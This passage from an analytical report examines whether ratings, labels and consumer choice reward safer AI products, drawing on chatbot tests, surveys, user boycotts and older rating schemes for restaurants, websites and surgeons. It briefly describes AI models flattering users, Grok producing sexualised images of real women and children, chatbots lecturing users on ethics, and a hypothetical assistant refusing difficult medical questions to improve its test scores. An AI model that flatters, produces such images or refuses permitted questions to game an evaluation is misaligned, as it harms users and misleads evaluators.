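| NPR | Not correctly debunking a false narrative | About 25% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources in an answer about elections | 90% |

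The figures don't contradict one another, because the testers asked different questions at different times and counted different things. But a reader who saw only one headline could conclude that chatbots are nearly always reliable or nearly always unreliable. A reader choosing between chatbots needs the ranking more than the overall rate, and the ranking is useful only if the test resembles how they will use the chatbot.

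Ratings also go out of date. After the voting test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to handle requests for voting advice better. Someone who chose a chatbot in December based on October's results might be relying on an outdated ranking.

#### AI systems as judges

AI could reduce the work involved in expert judgement. Cheng and colleagues used an AI model to classify whether replies endorsed the user's behaviour, after comparing its classifications with people's. They could then measure flattery across more than 11,000 requests, which no individual user could have done. The method works well for narrow questions that people can also answer, because they can check a sample of the results.

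Asking an AI assistant which AI product is safest is risky. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback followed an assistant's advice about half the time, even though the advice was always wrong. A user who can't judge AI products is unlikely to be better at judging an AI that recommends them. She would also have to consider whether the assistant's developer sells one of the products.

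#### Safety scorecards for companies

Some organisations grade AI companies instead of testing individual products. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives leading companies letter grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the index. The grades could help customers judge the credence qualities, such as how seriously a company takes rare but dangerous behaviour by its AI.

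It is hard to check how accurate such grades are. The obvious test would be whether companies with better grades later cause serious harm less often, but there are only a handful of companies to compare, serious failures are rare, and companies replace their models within months. Agreement among the experts wouldn't prove the grades accurate, because the experts may all have read the same documents.

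Graders also depend heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them. A scorecard based on that information would have left out OpenAI's restrictive contract clauses until Vox exposed them. A company could also earn a better grade by writing a good policy that it doesn't follow. Scorecards are more dependable on what outsiders can confirm, such as whether a company has published a safety plan or let independent testers examine a model before release. Customers who choose a company for these practices give its rivals a reason to adopt them, but still can't be sure that its product is safer.

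## Whether users reward safer AI with their custom

A user who knows which AI assistant is safer still has to choose it, pay for it and perhaps give up one she likes. Surveys can measure people's concern and what they say they would pay, but a careless developer loses revenue only if people stop using its products or never sign up.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Yet roughly 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained its models on those conversations, and only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Even that 18 percent may put little pressure on developers, because paying a developer more for a private plan gives it a reason to keep the ordinary plan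 less private.

Knowledge predicted action better than concern did. Users who knew the training policy had adopted 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as deleting their history, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more. Zou concludes that the gap between concern and action comes from a lack of information. That may be too hopeful, because people already determined to protect themselves are the most likely to have looked up the policy.

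### What people say they would pay

In a choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical products that differ in price and features, and the researcher calculates from their choices how much they would pay for each feature. Zou's participants made six such choices between AI plans. They would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

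These sums are large for a product that typically costs $20 a month, and they are probably too high, because nobody in the experiment had to pay, switch companies or accept worse answers. The plans also came with true descriptions of how they handled data, which most users of real assistants don't have.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real money, in which 50 coins were worth a dollar. The 610 participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or share personal data with an AI system and get a basket worth 35. If the data then leaked to a seller's pricing algorithm, they would lose 30 coins.

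Vague privacy risks put participants off using the AI more than known ones did. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the AI, the same as in a comparison group that faced a random surcharge instead of a leak. When they knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent, 34 percent of those sharing their age, gender and income used the AI, compared with 56 percent of the comparison group.

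Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, the extra value of the AI's basket, but those who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for verified labels. But bids could range from 0 to 30, so people who picked a number near the middle would also have averaged about 15. Bids were also similar in the comparison group, where no privacy was at stake.

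Health care is the field with the most choice experiments on AI. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 of them. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of 30 medical settings, and privacy mattered least in eight, four of which came from one study. Only one experiment listed safety separately from effectiveness, and safety came last. Patients may still care about harm, since much of a medical AI's safety comes from getting the diagnosis right. In one experiment, Australians would pay $79 for AI that assists with radiation therapy instead of acting autonomously, and $2 for control over their data.

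People may also be poor at judging what accuracy is worth. In *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, a Chinese experiment, participants would pay ¥5.92 to raise a chatbot's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent and ¥6.72 to raise it from 60 to 90 percent. The improvement from 70 to 90 percent was therefore worth only ¥0.80 to them, a difference well within the margin of error.

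Ordinary surveys are even weaker evidence. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, surveyed 11,000 people. Its *Over half of consumers will pay more for brands that are transparent* (2026) reports that 52 percent would pay extra, by 7 percent on average, for transparency about how AI uses their data. Spielwarenmesse's *Usercentrics report highlights growing importance of AI transparency* reports that 47 percent in the same survey said they had already cancelled, switched or spent less because of concerns about how AI uses their data.

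Trust may bring a developer more customers without letting it charge higher prices. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. If the same is true of trust in a particular developer, a safer developer would gain extra sales but would find it hard to obtain the price premium in Klein and Leffler's argument.

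### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

The largest recent test of whether users leave a developer over its conduct began with a dispute about military use. In February 2026, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused and lost its contract on February 27. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 28, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the same day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

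Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower:

| American users, around February 28 | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Up 295% on the day before |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775% on the day before |
| Claude downloads | Up 51% on the day before |
| ChatGPT's daily users | Down 2% on the week before |

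The last figure matters most to OpenAI's revenue. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if only 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reported the campaign's own count of 700,000 people. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimated that 10 million people were about 1 percent of ChatGPT's users, so the campaign's count was less than a tenth of a percent of them.

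In the earlier penalty example, a regulator could do without fines only if about 14 percent of customers were ready to leave. If 2 percent leave, the necessary fine falls from 0.50 to about 0.44. The comparison is rough, because the users were objecting to a contract and ChatGPT had not become less safe. More users might leave over a failure that hurt them.

Some of those who left had other complaints. Tom's Guide describes users who disliked ChatGPT's writing, or who asked for code and got a lecture on ethics. Claude appealed to them partly because it moralised less. Claude was also not safer in every respect, since it did much worse than ChatGPT in the voting test the following October.

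#### Whether the move lasted

Claude kept many of its new customers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that, in card data from 28 million Americans, the number paying for Claude rose 75 percent between January and June. But the dispute was only one cause. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) reports that the number grew fastest from late January through February, so much of that growth came before OpenAI signed its deal. Anthropic had also released new products and run a successful marketing campaign.

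Other measures suggest that part of the surge was temporary. TechRadar (2026) reported that Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, to 2.91 percent, then slipped to 2.66 percent in April. ChatGPT had been losing market share long before the boycott. Its share of the American chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

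YipitData followed a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 and found that most were still subscribers six months later. The share was 80.4 percent among those who had paid only for ChatGPT and 72.5 percent among those who had also been paying for Claude, and so already had an alternative. The second group made up only about 6 percent of the panel, so that group's higher rate of leaving lost OpenAI less than half a percent of the panel's subscribers. A loss that small would give OpenAI little commercial reason to abandon a Pentagon contract.

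### Grok's growth during a scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

Grok's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States rose from 12 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). That was a rise of 3.2 percentage points, compared with about one point a month during 2025. Kantrowitz (2026), who first reported the figures, noted that downloads surged just as news of the images broke.

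The timing does not prove that the images attracted the new users. Publicity of any kind can bring people to an app, and some users may have left in disgust while a larger number joined. App data may also exaggerate how much people rely on Grok, since only 1.8 percent of the users in Zou's June survey called it their main assistant. Still, any penalty from customers was too small to show in Grok's market share.

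The company changed its product only partly. It first limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Indicator reported, which gave users a reason to subscribe. Officials in Australia, Britain, France, Germany and India threatened action, and the European Commission called the images illegal. X then stopped Grok's account on the network from making them, but the separate Grok chatbot was still making them in February, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). The pressure on the company before these changes came from governments and public outrage, while Grok was gaining US market share.

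### How users brought back GPT-4o

The timeline in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) records that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in spring 2025 because the update was sycophantic. Whether customers would have left over it was therefore never tested. A few months later, customers persuaded OpenAI to bring back a model it had removed.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected, and the company restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

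A developer can respond to its customers within a day, even without a measurable loss of subscribers, if those who complain are paying and well organised. But the customers who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were asking for a model known for telling people what they wanted to hear. Customer pressure can therefore push a developer away from safety, as the experiments on flattery would predict. The evidence is mixed, because warmth is not the same as flattery and people also had practical reasons for wanting the model. *AI model shutdowns prompt emotional responses and user protests* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign, of which about 27 percent expressed attachment to the model and 13 percent mentioned relying on it for work.

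OpenAI was less accommodating the second time. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's following, because free users could not choose it. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported the day before the deadline that the plan had not changed. By then OpenAI had less to lose, and newer models offered some of the same warmth.

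### Business buyers

Companies are probably more discerning than consumers. They can run their own tests, and they can refuse to sign a contract unless the developer accepts an audit or agrees to pay for damage its AI causes. A single large contract may also be worth more to a developer than thousands of subscriptions.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, as saying that companies always "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end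 cost".

Airbnb seems to have dealt with the risk it could most easily see and would have to answer for, which was sending customers' data to China. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and the committees accept that this substantially reduces that risk. Hidden flaws are harder to rule out, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss them. No single company bears the harm from national dependence on Chinese technology.

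The committees also studied only three companies, and chose them because they used Chinese models, so the investigation would not include firms that considered the same models and rejected them. Both chairmen are Republicans who want Washington to support American alternatives, so they have a political reason to stress the dangers.

A company that downloads a model also has less leverage over its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. They therefore had no contract in which to demand an audit and no payments to withhold. The developer's revenue from the company (B) is zero whether or not the company adopts the model. The developer may still want wide adoption, for instance to charge large users later, as some new licences allow, but that incentive is weaker and slower.

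Customers may not know that an AI product is built on another company's model, so they may not think to judge that model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a company that bought Cursor because it trusted Anysphere had no easy way to find out that it was also relying on Moonshot's model.

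An older case from the committees' report is better evidence that buyers ignore warnings. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The warning was public and the buyers were businesses, but they were saving money on equipment that mostly endangered the country rather than themselves.

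Bargaining power also helps safety only if the buyer wants safety. The Pentagon, as powerful a customer as an AI company could have, used its power to demand fewer restrictions. The label it threatened to apply would have barred companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic, so one buyer's preference could have overridden the choices of many others. A federal judge later blocked the ban, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026).

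### What keeps users from switching

Users already have alternatives, so the main obstacle to rewarding safer AI lies elsewhere. Blacker (2026) reported that by March 2026 no chatbot app had more than half of daily users in the United States. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that only 17.6 percent of respondents used a single assistant, and interpreted this as a sign that switching is easy.

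But trying a second assistant is easier than leaving the first. In Zou's larger survey, four in five users had tried another assistant, while only 43 percent relied on different ones for different tasks. A person who adds Claude and keeps paying for ChatGPT rewards Anthropic without punishing OpenAI. This helps explain why Claude grew so quickly while ChatGPT lost so few subscribers.

Price was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices in Zou's experiment, more than any privacy feature. Capability matters too, and Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks but only 7 percent of users overall, which suggests that people choose largely by what they need done. Trust was less closely related to use. Among people who ranked both, 59 percent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but eight times as many users mainly used ChatGPT as mainly used Claude.

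Habit and stored data discourage users from switching even to a better product. An assistant may hold years of a user's conversations, files and preferences. Suppose a user values a rival's better privacy at $11 a month, but the rival costs $5 a month more and its weaker answers are worth $4 a month less to her. She gains $2 a month by switching. If moving her files and learning the new system takes $30 worth of her time, she needs 15 months to make up for it, and by then both companies will probably have replaced their models. Around the time of the boycott, Anthropic released a feature for importing another assistant's memory, which makes moving to Claude easier.

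Bundling can determine which AI people use before they compare the options. Google has built Gemini into its search engine, its Chrome browser and Android phones. In a year, Gemini's share of web traffic to chatbots rose from 6 to about 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*. Claude's share had reached 6 percent after its best month ever. A default setting on a phone seems to have influenced far more people's choice of chatbot than a boycott did.

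Many users don't choose which AI they use. In Zou's survey, only 28 percent of people with a paid Copilot plan bought it themselves, and the rest got it from an employer or a school. For ChatGPT, 79 percent bought their own. Public servants likewise use the AI tools their department has approved, and the department has paid for those tools even if they avoid them.

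## What grades, labels and seals achieved in other markets

Grades, labels and seals summarize someone else's test results as a letter, a number or a logo. Restaurants, websites and surgeons have had such ratings long enough for researchers to check whether the ratings worked.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three evenings in a row. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their health inspection results. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card for its window. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its numerical score.

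Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection records with sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once the county or city made display compulsory, revenue depended on the grade:

| Grade in the window | Revenue compared with before the cards |
|---|---|
| A | 5.7% higher |
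| B | 0.7% higher |
| C | 1% lower |

The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more a year than a B. This is good evidence that ordinary customers will act on a simple signal.

A customer response of this size would help an AI regulator but not replace it. In the earlier penalty example, a developer saves 0.5 by skipping safety work, and losing 5 percent of its customers would cost it only 0.2. The regulator would still need a fine, but it could be about 0.32 instead of 0.50.

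Inspection scores rose as well, from an average of about 75 to about 90. Around 10 points of that increase came from changes in how the county calculated scores. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to the cards where restaurants had to display them, and 3.3 points where display was optional.

Inspectors who knew that a B would cost a restaurant money might have marked more generously, so higher scores alone don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, and found that the grade cards had reduced them by 20 percent. They calculated that customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole drop, so the restaurants themselves must have improved.

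### Why the health benefit is now in doubt

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the 20 percent figure in 61 percent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) examined for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The three researchers had believed the figure too. But while designing a randomised trial of grading in Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect, and they wondered how the Los Angeles study had found one.

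Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added doctors' and laboratories' reports of illness. The longer record revealed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the original study began. Los Angeles recovered from it in much the same way as neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades:

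| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak. The end of the outbreak therefore looked like an effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the rest of southern California, they found the same apparent effect, although no county there had changed its grading policy in those years.

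The model also had a technical flaw. Jin and Leslie used digestive illnesses that food doesn't cause, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. These are the average changes in the logarithm of admissions after grading began:

| | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Food-related illness | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive illness | +0.08 | +0.09 |

The effect of the grades should be the change in food-related illness in Los Angeles relative to elsewhere, minus the same relative change in other digestive illness. That is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or close to zero. But the original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed a single trend outside Los Angeles, averaging −0.05. This leaves out most of the fall in food-related illness there, so the model wrongly estimates an effect of −0.28, a drop of about a quarter.

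In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across the whole region. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) reports that Jin and Leslie also accepted that the corrected model was more trustworthy.

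Handan-Nader and Ho give good reasons to doubt this. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants to inspect, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually across Southern California, which covers more than 55,000 square miles. The original model instead estimates an effect of the same size across the region within three months. Illness in the region had also been falling since 1994.

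The outbreak came mainly from one large egg ranch. Egg producers responded by testing for salmonella, vaccinating hens and tightening safety procedures, which probably did much to end it. Customers who chose restaurants by grade couldn't have had the same effect, because a restaurant with a spotless kitchen could still buy contaminated eggs.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But without the health result, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspection. Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. In Los Angeles, about 70 percent of restaurants scored above 90 by the end of 1998, so an A no longer distinguished a restaurant from most of its competitors.

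The reanalysis doesn't rule out an effect of grades on health. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues warned that the improved methods can't reliably detect even substantial effects. When they compare Los Angeles with the rest of southern California over the original five years, their estimate of the effect of compulsory display is zero, but the margin of error includes a fall in admissions of up to about 18 percent.

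### Where buyers see the signal, and when sellers hide it

Diners in Los Angeles saw a restaurant's grade at the door. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores online, where many people choose a restaurant. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent compared with other restaurants. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another, which suggests that some of them improved their hygiene.

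In an experiment by Tsai and others (2011), people shopped online with real money. When the search results included a simple privacy rating for each shop, shoppers tended to choose shops with better ratings, and some paid more to do so. Shoppers could read the shops' privacy policies without the ratings, but few people do so while shopping.

When sellers can choose whether to display a grade, buyers have to guess what a missing grade means, and it doesn't always mean poor quality. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 percent of inspections there led to a posted grade, and that among restaurants with an A, the cleaner ones were less likely to post it. In theory, customers should assume the worst about a missing grade, so every restaurant except the worst would post its grade to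 avoid being mistaken for a worse one. Bederson and colleagues think that some very clean restaurants stay silent to show that they don't need the grade.

A diner in Maricopa who avoided every restaurant without a grade would therefore have missed some of the cleanest kitchens. The same could happen with AI safety tests if developers choose whether to publish the results. A developer with no published result might have failed the test, or might have thought its reputation was good enough without one.

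Reputation keeps some restaurants clean. Leslie and Jin found in *Reputation Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* that chain restaurants have a reason to maintain hygiene, although franchised branches tend to free-ride on the chain's reputation. The incentive is also stronger when more customers come back. A café that serves mostly tourists has less to lose from a dirty kitchen, so a hygiene grade is more useful there than at a neighbourhood restaurant.

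### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites to see whether those with the seal were more trustworthy. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and measured how much junk mail followed. It also installed the site's downloads on a test computer to check for spyware. Edelman also examined a stricter seal from BBBOnLine, which required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau.

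| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a user who looked for the seal was more than twice as likely to end up on an untrustworthy site as one who avoided it. The difference was smaller, but still statistically significant, among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests of trustworthiness.

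Economists call it adverse selection when the sellers with the most to hide are the keenest to be certified. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and brings a site 1,000 extra sign-ups. An honest site earns $3 per sign-up, so it would lose $2,000 by buying the seal. A site that sells its users' addresses to spammers earns $8 per sign-up, so it would gain $3,000. Only sites that sell addresses will buy the seal, unless the certifier turns them away.

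TRUSTe had little financial reason to refuse sites, since it charged those it certified up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from those it refused. It revoked only two certifications in ten years and required no changes in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later sued Gratis, and the case revealed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

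TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, which Edelman had circulated in draft. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every site had to make changes before it could pass. Both claims may be true and consistent with Edelman's results, because the seal and the tests covered different things. TRUSTe checked how sites handled personal information and disclosed its use, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal.

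But most people who saw the word "trust" on a checkout page wouldn't have known this, and Edelman argues they took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. An AI assistant with a certificate for data protection could benefit from the same mistake. The woman looking after her father's medicines might assume somebody had also checked its medical advice.

#### How a worthless seal survives

If users had learned that the seal was a bad sign, websites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly and judge a seal by the companies that used to carry it. TRUSTe started with reputable firms. By his measure, none of its 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the figures show that TRUSTe recruited worse sites over time, but not whether the original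 members had changed.

Websites could test whether a seal attracted customers by showing it to only some visitors, and hundreds kept renewing their seals. Edelman also cites research on price comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. So a label can change what people buy without helping them tell good sellers from bad.

BBBOnLine's results look better, but they rest on three untrustworthy sites out of 287, and the difference from other sites could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the BBBOnLine seal appeared less trustworthy than the rest, though that difference was not significant either. BBBOnLine's stricter checks also took time. It built up a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates in all, and then closed the privacy programme to new applicants. The US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed both seals in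 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, but BBBOnLine covered very few sites, and sites with the other seal turned out to be more likely than others to be untrustworthy.

### How surgeons protected their scores

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see things that a database misses. The database may record that a patient has diabetes, for instance, but not how severe it is.

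Surgeons could therefore improve their scores by choosing healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 1 percent die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10 percent die. Her death rate is 2.8 percent. If she turns the very ill patients away, it falls to 1 percent. But if a fifth of those patients die without the operation, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 people rises from 2.8 to 4.8. Her published score would still improve unless the risk adjustment fully accounted for the difference between the two groups.

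Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with the records of nearly 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but they can't choose who has a heart attack. By following everyone who had one, the researchers could see what happened to the patients whom surgeons avoided. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states:

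| Group | What changed after the report cards |
|---|---|
| Bypass patients | About 4 to 5% less ill before surgery |
| Bypass patients | Deaths within a year down by about 1 percentage point |
| Sicker heart attack patients | Readmissions for heart failure up by about 2.3 percentage points |
| Sicker heart attack patients | Further heart attacks up by about 0.5 percentage points |

Dranove and colleagues think deaths among bypass patients fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. Some earlier studies of New York had looked only at bypass patients and concluded that surgery had improved. In a survey Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Healthier heart attack patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly, while hospital spending rose for both healthier and sicker patients.

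The report cards did some good. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, as should happen if information helps people find the best care. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, which is too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to invest in better care. They also suggest that states could make it harder to avoid sick patients by reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation.

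Report cards can also improve quality when patients don't use them. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, separated Pennsylvania surgeons' response to profit from their wish to do well. New information about their own performance affected them four times as much as the profit incentive did. If engineers at AI developers respond similarly, publishing safety results could be worthwhile even if customers ignore them.

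An AI developer could protect its score much as the surgeons did, by making its assistant refuse difficult questions. An assistant that declined to discuss drug interactions would make fewer medical errors in a test, but the woman with the sick father would have to look for an answer elsewhere, perhaps from a worse source. Testers can discourage this by counting refusals as well as errors.

### Ratings above a legal minimum

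Every new car sold in the United States must meet federal safety standards, which keep the worst products off the market. The government's crash-test star ratings help buyers choose among the cars that meet those standards. Buyers who ignore the ratings still get a car with airbags, because the standards require them.

Carmakers redesign their cars in response to ratings, sometimes too narrowly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that side, but when the institute later ran the same test on the passenger side, several cars with top driver's-side ratings did much worse.

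Singapore combines a label with a legal minimum for devices that connect to the internet. Its cybersecurity label has four levels and is compulsory for home routers but voluntary for most other products. A buyer who doesn't understand the label still gets a router that meets basic security requirements.

### What AI products have in common with these cases

The cases differ in who does the measuring and in what stands behind the result:

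| | Who measures | Who pays the measurer | Signal | Visible at the moment of choice | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurants | County inspectors | The county | One letter | Yes, in the window | Yes, it can close a restaurant |
| TRUSTe | Private certifier | The website | Seal | Yes, on the website | No |
| BBBOnLine | Private certifier | The website | Seal | Yes, on the website | No |
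| Heart surgeons | State agencies | The state | Death rates | Rarely in an emergency | Yes, reporting is compulsory |
| American cars | Government and insurers' institute | Taxpayers and insurers | Stars and grades | Yes, stars on the window sticker | Yes, safety standards |
| Singapore's devices | Manufacturers and laboratories, under a government scheme | Manufacturers | Four levels | Yes, on the packaging | Yes, for routers |

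Current ratings of AI products lack several of the features that helped elsewhere. App stores show buyers ratings from other users, who may have scored an assistant highly because it flattered them. Safety grades and test results are on other websites, so buyers have to look for them. The groups that publish them can't withdraw a failing assistant from sale, whereas Los Angeles could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row.

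AI safety is also harder to sum up in a single grade than kitchen hygiene is. Inspectors in Los Angeles deducted three points for evidence of cockroaches and five for food at the wrong temperature, and they could use the same list for every restaurant. An AI assistant may be safe for writing letters but dangerous for medical advice, so a single grade could mislead the people with the most at stake. Separate grades for medical advice, privacy and other concerns would be more accurate, but fewer people would read them.

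AI ratings also go out of date faster. Los Angeles inspected restaurants about twice a year, and an assistant might have several new versions in that time. But a developer that wants to fix a fault can often update the assistant for all its customers at once.

Finally, many AI products are built on the same few models. Cursor's coding tool, for example, ran on a model from Moonshot. If a model has a hidden flaw, grading each product separately may miss it, or find it repeatedly without fixing it, much as restaurant inspections couldn't have stopped contamination at the egg ranch. It would be cheaper to test the model before other companies build on it, and then test each product for problems its own developer might have added.

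## Harm to people who did not choose the product

A buyer who knows exactly how safe each AI product is may still choose the more dangerous one if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a shopkeeper is choosing between two AI assistants to order stock and answer emails. The safer one costs $5 more a month. It prevents $2 of expected harm to her and $20 to other people, such as suppliers who would otherwise receive false orders.

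| Per month | Ordinary assistant | Safer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $25 |
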